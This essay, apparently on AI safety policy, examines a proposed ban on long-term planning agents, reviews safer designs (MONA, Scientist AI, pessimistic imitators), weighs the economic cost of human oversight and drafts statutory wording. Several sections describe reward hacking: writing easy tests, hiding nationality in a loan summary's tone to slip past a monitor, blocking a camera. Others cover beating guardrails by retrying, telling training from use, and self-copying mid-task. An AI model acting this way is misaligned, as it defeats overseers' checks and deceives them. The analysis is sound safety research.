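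Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make the teacher behave more normally. Silences stayed about as frequent in the 10-nat runs and became more frequent in the 20-nat runs. A developer tracking average drift per word would see it fall and could wrongly conclude that the model was becoming more like the imitator.

The experiment produced a sullen teacher, which is far less serious than a takeover, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the full failure. Real imitators are also much cruder than the one in the theorem. But reward training still found a simple behaviour that people rarely display and that the imitator, Mixtral, failed to rule out, so Mixtral was not a safe anchor even for this trivial goal.

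They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models put the chance of an action at 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. As long as the set includes the true model, any system that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person.

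The imitator asks for help less often over time, but perhaps not quickly. The guarantee is that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the probability could fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator, or a good enough approximation, for a large model. For now, an imitator with long-horizon rewards added should count as a reward-seeker under the rule, no matter how good the imitator is.

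### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic training keeps the reward but removes the long horizon. In the earlier arithmetic, the agent had to give up 10 steps of reward to seize control of its reward. If training counts only the current step, obeying earns 0.8 and starting a takeover earns nothing, so the agent obeys. Unfortunately, an agent trained this way would also have no reason to lay foundations before building a wall.

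Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, written at Google DeepMind, get round this by having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the expected rewards over the whole horizon, MONA chooses the action that maximises

r(now) + the overseer's approval.

The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for the rest of the task, but must judge it before seeing the results. The agent can then learn to take preparatory steps, because the overseer understands their purpose. It gains nothing from starting a scheme whose first step doesn't look useful to the overseer, even if the scheme would work later.

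MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by taking two or more steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments that encourage this behavior, and used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA in each.

In the first, a small version of Google's Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct tests that were far too easy, then poor code that passed them. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set that the researchers held back. Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training rewarded making the tests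 easy.

In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same figures, it mentioned very little disposable income, then rejected the loan based on that gloomier tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference to its performance.

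The third was a grid in which the agent pushes boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both, and the extra point offsets up to 100 extra moves. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the fully myopic one didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating, even when the approval was very noisy.

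These tests are small. The two with language models have only two steps each, and the longer one is a toy problem. But they show that a short horizon can prevent a hack that nobody has detected, which a design-based rule would require. MONA does this by leaving the first step of the hack unrewarded, so it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising bad behaviour.

The overseer's independence proved essential. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because its hints made the frozen copy decide "correctly". Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from an overseer who imagines finishing the task personally to one who lets the agent finish and passes on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Training code could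 therefore show a horizon of one step even though the approval reflected later outcomes, so an inspector would have to check where the approval came from.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A programming agent can write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. The size of a step therefore matters, because an overseer can judge one line of code, but a whole program can contain a good deal of harm. MONA also can't remove goals that a model picked up earlier, for example by imitating people. And it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder, and a MONA overseer would probably not have approved it.

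Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it. They expected that to change once models could hide their cheating or looked capable of copying themselves.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's group wants a system that understands the world as well as any planner but has no goals. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. The 2025 proposal had two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), again including Cohen, made the design more exact and added a mathematical argument for its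 safety.

Software first labels the training data. It marks direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and records nearly everything else as a communication act, so that "the drug is safe" becomes "this company wrote on this date that the drug is safe". The second statement is true even if the drug is deadly. The drug's safety is a separate, hidden variable that the system has to estimate from all the evidence, including the company's reasons for making the claim.

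Training then produces a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain the answer, and the predictor evaluates each one. For example, if the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, the Explainer might generate a storm as a possible explanation. Suppose the predictor gives the storm a probability of 0.3, and closure a probability of 0.8 with a storm and 0.1 without one. The probability of closure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and a person can read and check the storm explanation.

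The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, surrounding software asks how likely the release is to cause a listed harm, and compares this with the likelihood if it releases nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software returns no prediction. The comparison uses log-odds,

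ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[b/(1 − b)],

where p is the probability of harm with the answer and b the probability without it. If b is 1%, the difference is about 3.7. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand comes to 6.9, so the measure is sensitive to small risks that grow sharply.

The same check can be applied to another company's agent. The agent proposes an action, such as *AI Safety*'s example of installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the harm before the agent acts. This is the first planned use. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine article, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and testing the main components at scale.

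Experience with other predictive guardrails suggests caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that get no forecast of risk, agents that may consult one and ignore it, and agents whose actions a forecast can block, and finds that the forecasts do not always improve safety. One difficulty is that an agent that can revise a blocked action and try again may eventually find a version the guardrail misses. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions and the agent tries 100 versions with independent chances of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. *AI Safety* accordingly treats Scientist AI as one layer, alongside independent checks and operational controls.

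### Could the predictor have goals of its own?

LawZero's approach begins with a training condition it calls consequence-invariance. Nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers can't choose between two saved versions by their accuracy after release, since that would favour forecasts that came true because people believed them. They may still add later events to a new predictor's training data as ordinary records of what happened.

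A hidden goal might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

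The algebra is sound, but it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many false reassurances that fit together. If a plot requires 40 of them, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 40 occurring is one in 10^40. But if a single misconception about biology produced all 40, the chance could be close to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their guarantee and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

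Others worry that a system that predicts scheming people must learn to scheme. Separating facts from communication acts is supposed to let the system predict such people without sharing their aims, much as a detective can work out what a murderer will do next without wanting anyone dead. The system is trained to explain why someone wrote a threat and is never rewarded for writing the next one. This is a better answer to the worry than ordinary language models allow. But LawZero has published requirements for the sorting software, not a finished algorithm, and the assumption that the system will prefer factual explanations to imitation needs testing.

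A model's answers may also fail to reflect what it has worked out internally. The Explainer helps because its written reasons contribute to the answer, and a false reason tends to clash with other probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that it can't expose knowledge that the network never puts into words. In work on other models, LawZero researchers found that open language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect disturbances to their internal activity. The models could also learn to tell dropout, a disturbance that developers use in training, from random noise, which developers sometimes add when a model is in use. A system that can tell training from use could behave differently in each, which might let a hidden goal escape notice.

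### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program can give a goal to a predictor that has none. The program lists possible actions, asks for each one, "If I do this, how likely is it that my company will dominate the market in ten years?", and carries out the action with the highest answer. In symbols, it chooses the a that maximises

Q(goal | a),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. The predictor supplies the world model, the program supplies the planning, and the wording of the question sets the horizon. Together they fit Cohen's phrase about long-term planning agents with a learned model of the world, although neither does alone. A better predictor also makes a better planner.

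Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees cover only the predictor, not the safety of agents built on it. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, lists using the predictor as an agent among Bengio's longer-term aims in his summary of an interview. LawZero replies that such an agent's goals would sit in ordinary code, which people can read, and that every action would have to pass the guardrail. This is an advantage over goals buried in billions of weights, and it suits a regulator who wants to judge systems by their design, but it assumes that whoever writes the program wants the guardrail there.

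Such a loop won't plan well by brute force. With ten possible actions a day, there are 10^30 month-long plans, far too many to ask about. The program needs something to suggest promising plans, and an imitator does that well. Choosing the best of 1,000 human-like plans shifts behaviour away from the imitator by at most about 6 nats, less than the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment, so one such choice leaves the system fairly close to what people do. The risk comes mainly from repeated selection, which is easy to add. If the program chooses this way at each of 100 steps, the total shift can approach 600 nats.

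Imitators can become agents with even less work. Given the diary of a brilliant engineer, a model that continues text will write the next entry. Scaffolding, the software around the model, can then carry out that entry and add the result to the diary. If the engineer would plan years ahead, a good imitation will too. Scaffolding can also give memory to Scientist AI's predictor, which keeps none between questions as a precaution against long-term schemes.

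### What it takes to undo the safety

Only the narrow tools come close to being safe from a takeover by design. Someone who wanted to turn a protein model into a planner that can outwit people would have to teach it about people, computers and money, which amounts to building another system. A regulator could approve a narrow tool once, based on its design, and leave misuse within its field to other rules.

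A MONA agent is harder to classify. Its safety comes from training, so wrapping it in software doesn't restore the incentive to scheme. However, a program that searches among its suggestions could bring back some long-range planning. Anyone with the weights can also resume training with a long horizon. The agent would have to lose its permitted status if that happened, or if the developer began to base the overseer's approval on results.

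General predictors and imitators are safe only while nobody adds to them. Scientist AI's training may well keep the predictor honest, but the guardrail is separate software, and someone with a copy of the weights could leave it out. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers prevents that and stops outsiders from retraining the model, but it doesn't stop a customer from asking a thousand questions and acting on the best answer. A rule that allowed such systems would have to cover the software that uses their answers, including software the developer didn't write.

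## How much economic value the safer designs keep

If a rule on predictors also covers the software that acts on their answers, people will often have to act on the answers themselves. Premise 4 depends partly on how much their time costs. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that cheap, high-quality imitations of people might make the economy grow "unfathomably". When the chair asked about other benefits, Cohen replied that cheaper production was about all anyone could ask of technology.

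In 2023 he had no example of AI replacing people rather than helping them, so he used the example of horses being replaced by the combustion engine. Osborne added that software can work around the clock without distraction, in as many copies as the available computers can run. An imitator has these advantages as much as a planner does.

The size of the gain depends mostly on how much of the work the imitators can do. If they did 60% of it at a twentieth of the cost, and people did the rest at the old cost, the total cost would fall by 57%. Even if the imitators were free, it would fall by only 60%. If they could do 90% at a twentieth of the cost, it would fall by about 86%. A modest gap in ability between permitted and forbidden designs could therefore make a large difference to the savings.

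### The argument that tools lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the gap in economic value would be large. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, for "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, which shows the driver the best route but leaves the driving to them. Branwen replied that people want to reach their destination rather than get good directions.

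His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and software makes the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the software gets.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

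Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. A system that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog, and does better if it can ask for cats. In a simple problem such as finding a cut-off point between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, a learner needs roughly 1,000 random examples, but only about 10 if it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

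Much of this agency would be legal under Cohen's proposal. A program that requests more cat photos, or spends longer on a hard question, has no long-term plan for the world. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also counts attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on parts of its input, as agency, and ordinary language models use attention when they imitate text. AlphaGo was trained to choose moves that lead to victory many moves later, which is much closer to what Cohen would restrict, although a Go program isn't dangerous enough to be covered.

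The economic argument doesn't exactly fit Cohen's line between banned and permitted designs either. It applies to tools that need a person to act on their advice, but Cohen would also let an AI that imitates an accountant do the accounts alone, which avoids the cost of supervision. However, the imitator has no obvious way to become much better at accounting than the people it copies, apart from working faster and never getting tired.

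### Where a prediction is the product

Breast-cancer screening is a good example of what a narrow tool can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

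Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Hurricane forecasting is an even clearer example, because the forecast cannot affect the storm. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading conventional models, which simulate atmospheric physics.

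Cohen's rule would allow these valuable systems. But the comparisons are with radiologists and conventional weather models, not with long-term planning agents, so they don't show how much a ban would cost. They also come from fields where the customer mainly wants a judgement. A company that wants its payroll software built and maintained needs thousands of actions carried out, and predictions are a poor substitute for that work.

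### What agents and reinforcement learning add

Customers are paying for AI that includes agents. Anthropic, which sells coding agents as well as a chatbot, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). By 31 October, its run-rate, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

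These figures cover the whole company and don't separate agents from everything else. They also don't show what the same customers would pay for a model trained only to imitate. But they do indicate how hard the industry might fight a ban. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, about 11 times its run-rate. Even a moderate loss of sales would hurt a company with obligations that large.

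Test scores also don't show how much of a model's performance came from training with rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

An older experiment isolates the effect better because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

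An imitator may be able to recover some of that gain without rewards. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems as versions trained with rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models better at producing, on the first try, answers they could already find occasionally.

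A developer could therefore run a permitted imitator 200 times and keep the answer that passes a check. That would multiply the computing bill, but in coding and mathematics it might still be cheap compared with hiring a person. This method wouldn't work well for a marketing campaign, where nobody can tell for months which of 200 plans was right. The models in that study were also much weaker than those of late 2026, whose longer training may have taught them things their base models would almost never produce.

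### What it costs to check each step

The cost of human approval is easier to estimate. Take a task that costs $480 when a person does it (eight hours at $60 an hour) and $20 when an agent does it in 50 steps. The agent saves $460 if it works alone. If a person on the same wage must approve every step, and each approval takes m minutes at $1 a minute, the share of the saving that remains is

1 − 50m/460.

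| Minutes per approval | Cost of approvals | Total cost | Share of saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | 100% |
| 1 | $50 | $70 | 89% |
| 5 | $250 | $270 | 46% |
| 9.2 | $460 | $480 | 0% |

The economic loss depends on how quickly a person can check the work. A person can approve the wording of a routine email at a glance, but a change to a bank's payment system may take longer to check than to write. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds, were the first AI products to succeed. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it continues to depend on human time.

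OpenAI researchers measured something close to this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected real work tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, which cost $361. An expert took 109 minutes to review the AI's work, which cost $86.

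GPT-5's work cost less than a dollar per task, which made it 474 times cheaper than a person if nobody checked it. But the experts preferred it to the professional's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and does the task personally whenever the AI's version isn't better, the expected cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307.

Trying the AI once is only 1.18 times cheaper than not using it. Letting the expert ask for new attempts until one is good enough raises the figure to 1.63. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, trying the AI once cost more than not using it.

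Better models would improve these figures only up to a point. Even if the AI's version were always better, the cost would still be about $87 because the expert would have to read it, so faster review would help more than cheaper AI. With review, the AI would be about four times cheaper than a person, compared with hundreds of times cheaper without it. That would still keep about 76% of the money saved by using the AI without review.

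The calculation understates the AI's value in some ways. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people would get better at prompting and reviewing with practice, and that experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work acceptable but worse than the professional's. They also leave out the cost of reviewing human work, which many employers already pay. But they don't count the cost of disasters either, and experts rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If one piece of work in 100 were catastrophic and an $86 review of each piece always caught it, the reviews would save money whenever a catastrophe cost more than $8,600.

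### Why companies would rather check at the end

The reviewers in that study looked only at finished work. Checking once is usually cheaper than approving every step, and Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how strongly this can push companies towards letting AI work alone. In their model, the AI does a chain of steps, a person checks the final result, and the AI starts again if it has failed. The expected cost of checking is

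t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the cost of one check and each q is the probability that the AI gets that step right.

In one example with three steps, the AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first, 30% on the second and 90% on the third. Assigning each step to whoever would take less time on it gives the first two to a person, and the whole task takes 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to the AI, with one check at the end, takes 15.6. Letting the AI attempt even the step it usually gets wrong saves time because having a person do that step would interrupt the sequence that a single check can cover.

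If a final check of the $480 task takes 20 minutes, each attempt costs $40, including $20 for the agent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes all 50 steps only 7.7% of the time, so the average cost per completed task is about $520, and approving each step is far cheaper. At 99% per step, the agent succeeds 60.5% of the time and the average cost falls to about $66. That is less than the roughly $71 it would cost with a one-minute approval of each step, allowing for repeated steps. Companies would therefore tend to drop the step-by-step checks as agents became more capable.

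Checking only the final result is enough if a bad result is the only thing that can go wrong. It wouldn't catch an agent that copied itself to another computer at step 12 and then produced an excellent report. Checks during the task would be the most useful against the danger Cohen describes, but companies have the least commercial reason to keep them.

### Whether supervised AI is worth less

Human involvement can improve an agent's results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which an agent working with a person did better than one working alone. The person can correct mistakes and supply information that the agent lacks, such as what the customer meant. This resembles the early years of advanced chess, when people teamed up with programs whose weaknesses differed from their own. The studies are good evidence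 that supervision can be worth its cost now, but the benefit may shrink as agents improve.

The economic value of safer designs may also shrink because human supervisors get worse at their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents damage people's ability to oversee them. Someone who approves 400 correct steps in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that even effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine an agent's main attraction, that it works by itself.

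*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous and non-autonomous AI in a theoretical model of a whole economy. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. Autonomous AI can take either role, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because limiting AI to advice leaves some computing power idle. But the least knowledgeable people earn more when AI only advises, since it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs.

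The first result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because limiting how firms may use a plentiful resource will rarely raise output in a model where nothing can go badly wrong. Ide and Talamàs prove the direction of the difference but do not establish its size for a real economy. They also distinguish AI that acts from AI that advises, so an imitator that worked alone would count as autonomous even though Cohen would permit it.

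None of these studies gives a good estimate of how much economic value a ban on long-term planners would lose. Patwardhan and colleagues come closest, but they studied models from 2025, set tasks with complete instructions, and compared reviewed work with unreviewed work rather than permitted designs with forbidden ones. A proper test would give the same jobs to a strong imitator, an agent trained with MONA and an agent trained for long-term reward, and compare the value of what they produced. Without such a test, Cohen's claim that the safer designs keep great value is plausible, but it would be a guess to say that they keep nearly all the economic value.

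### When a small loss is decisive

A company that pays for one-minute approvals keeps 89% of the saving on the $480 task, but a competitor that skips them can undercut it. The task costs the first company $70 and the competitor $20, so the competitor can charge $60, take the customers and still make $40 on each task. Customers will choose the cheaper company even though both are much cheaper than a person.

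Catalini and colleagues make the same point about the economy as a whole. Using unchecked agents becomes "privately rational" because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. That is a good reason not to rely on companies to choose safer designs voluntarily. Branwen's prediction that agents will displace tools is also most convincing in a market without rules.

The cost of approvals is a weaker argument against a ban. If every company had to pay it, none would lose customers as a result, and buyers could still get the work for about $70 instead of $480. Companies would still be tempted to cheat, however. Approvals cost $50 a task, so a company that did a million tasks a year could save $50 million by skipping them. It could save nearly as much by having an employee click "approve" every five seconds, which would cost about $4 a task, and its records would still show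 full human oversight.

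## What a design-based rule would have to say

A company that could save $50 million a year by skipping checks would look for loopholes in a ban. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues gave lawmakers only an outline of a law, which would forbid developers from building dangerously capable long-term planning agents, require them to report to a regulator, and control the resources needed to build such agents. Cohen told Jakub Kraus, who interviewed him for the Center for AI Policy, that the core of the law would be the definition of these agents plus "proxies for capability level".

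With a ban alone, the regulator can act only after somebody breaks it, and if Cohen is right about the danger, that may be too late. Reports would let the regulator learn about a project before it is finished, and controls on resources would hinder a company that never reports. Those resources include computer chips as well as large trained models that somebody could turn into planners.

Reporting also needs an institution to receive the reports. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most work on AI governance concerns what the rules should be, and that law must also provide the means of making and applying them. One example is a register of frontier models. A ban on certain designs would need at least such a register, because a regulator can't examine a model's design without knowing that the model exists.

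### Too narrow or too broad

A law that banned "dangerous planning" would leave engineers guessing what it covered, so the text has to name something easier to check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes several laws that named the wrong thing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so they were never technically in orbit. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered these missiles until 1979.

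More recently, in October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to fall just within the limits. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of any such redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The department announced its rule against the modified chips in October 2023.

Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of a driverless car also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

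A ban on planners could be too narrow or too broad. If it covered reinforcement learning with a discount factor above 0.99, a developer could avoid it by using 0.989 or a method that has no discount factor. If it covered all software that compares plans by their expected results, it would include satnavs. Cohen accepts some false alarms because a missed planner could be catastrophic. However, a law that banned satnavs would soon be repealed, and dangerous planners would then no longer be banned either.

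### Which facts about training count

The law could start with the objective, allowing imitation and banning reinforcement learning over a long horizon. But these can be the same calculation. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training moves its weights in the direction

Σ R(i) × ∇ log π(i),

where π(i) is the probability the model gives to attempt i, R(i) is the reward for that attempt, and ∇ log π(i) is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. Imitation learning uses the same sum without R.

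Suppose a company has its model run 1,000 simulated businesses for a year each. It keeps the records of the ten most profitable and trains the model to imitate them. This has the same effect as giving those ten attempts a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. The training code would contain only imitation, but the model would learn what makes money over a year.

The law should therefore apply according to what influences training, whatever the technique is called. It could define the horizon as the longest delay between an action and an event that can affect how strongly training reinforces that action. This definition would cover the company with the simulated businesses, as well as a supposedly short-horizon system whose overseer bases approval on final outcomes. Methods that discount later rewards gradually would need a cut-off. If the cut-off were 5% of the weight of an immediate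 reward, a discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of about 298 steps, and 0.999 about 2,994.

Even this definition can be too broad. Publishers keep printing books that sell, so a model that imitates famous novels learns from text that people selected for its long-term success. The law could avoid this by counting only selection that the developer carries out or pays for.

The rule would also have to address where a model's training data came from. A developer could train an imitator, without using any rewards, on the output of a banned planner and get a model that behaves much like the planner.

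The law should classify a system by what its training rewarded, regardless of what the developer intended, because a company that only wanted a better programmer might accidentally get a long-term planner. Cohen and colleagues define their class as algorithms "designed to produce plans", which can be read as a test of intention. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites similar wording in the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It points out that such wording isn't meant to prevent anyone from making the forbidden thing by accident.

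### When the duty begins and who sets the threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. If the law bans building the system, the regulator needs to know earlier. For a similar reason, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked states in 1992 to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. States had previously submitted designs up to 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI developer could likewise file its plans when it reserves the chips for a large training run, and report any later change to the data or rewards before making it.

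Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. This supports regulating the development process instead of waiting to judge the finished network. But an audit can only establish that a company followed its declared process, which could still produce a dangerous planner if the law doesn't describe such planners well.

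The law also needs a capability threshold, and American controls on supercomputer exports show how quickly one can become outdated. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the figure repeatedly, to 85,000 million in 2000, doubling it about once a year on average. By then, buyers could also link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers.

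Officials raised that limit because powerful computers had become common. A threshold for planners would have to fall as methods improve, because planners would not become safer by becoming common. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.5 × 10^24 in a year and 5.5 × 10^22 in five years. The last figure is less than a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The law would eventually apply to university laboratories and small companies, even if its drafters had tried to spare them.

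A legislature would struggle to keep up with this. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. In the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the head of a new international agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it.

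A design-based law could use compute as a first filter, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends, by requiring a declaration above one compute threshold and then examining the design. It would still need a second threshold to define "dangerously capable", because no test can safely determine whether a system is.

### Research, retraining and added software

An exemption for research would be far too wide, because companies can describe almost all work on new models as research. Exempting small systems would be safer, and researchers who study how planners misbehave could still learn a lot from grid games and small language models. A ban on building large planners also needn't stop anyone from writing about them, which matters in the United States, where courts have treated computer code as protected expression. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025),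 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go further by restricting some research into algorithms.

A permitted model can become a forbidden one through retraining. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the earlier example of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25, so a company could add 10^25 operations of long-horizon reward training without reaching it. SB 53's method of adding later training compute to the original total is better for this purpose.

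Copying a model doesn't change its design, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them and the developer can't recall them. The law would therefore have to treat the largest permitted models as controlled resources. This would end the free release of such models, a substantial loss that is easy to overlook in a proposal to leave safer designs alone.

Scaffolding is even harder to regulate, because the person who adds it may never train a model. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows, controls and can prevent. Under that principle, a customer who builds a planner around a permitted predictor should be responsible for the planner. Hadfield also discusses registering and identifying autonomous agents, which could create a record of such customers.

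### An illustrative article

A national law based on these choices might read as follows. The numbers are only examples. The 10^25 limit would cover the leading coding agents now on sale.

> 1. The purpose of this article is to prevent anyone from building an AI system that could escape human control in pursuit of a distant goal. Courts must interpret it to serve that purpose.
> 2. No one may build a covered agent, whether by training a model or by combining models with other software.
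> 3. A covered agent is a system that (a) selects actions, or has learned to select them, by their consequences for a goal; (b) takes account of consequences more than 100 actions or 24 hours away; and (c) uses models whose training took more than 10^25 operations in total, including retraining and the training of any AI system the developer used to produce data.
> 4. If a developer selects training examples by their results, the model counts as having learned from those results.
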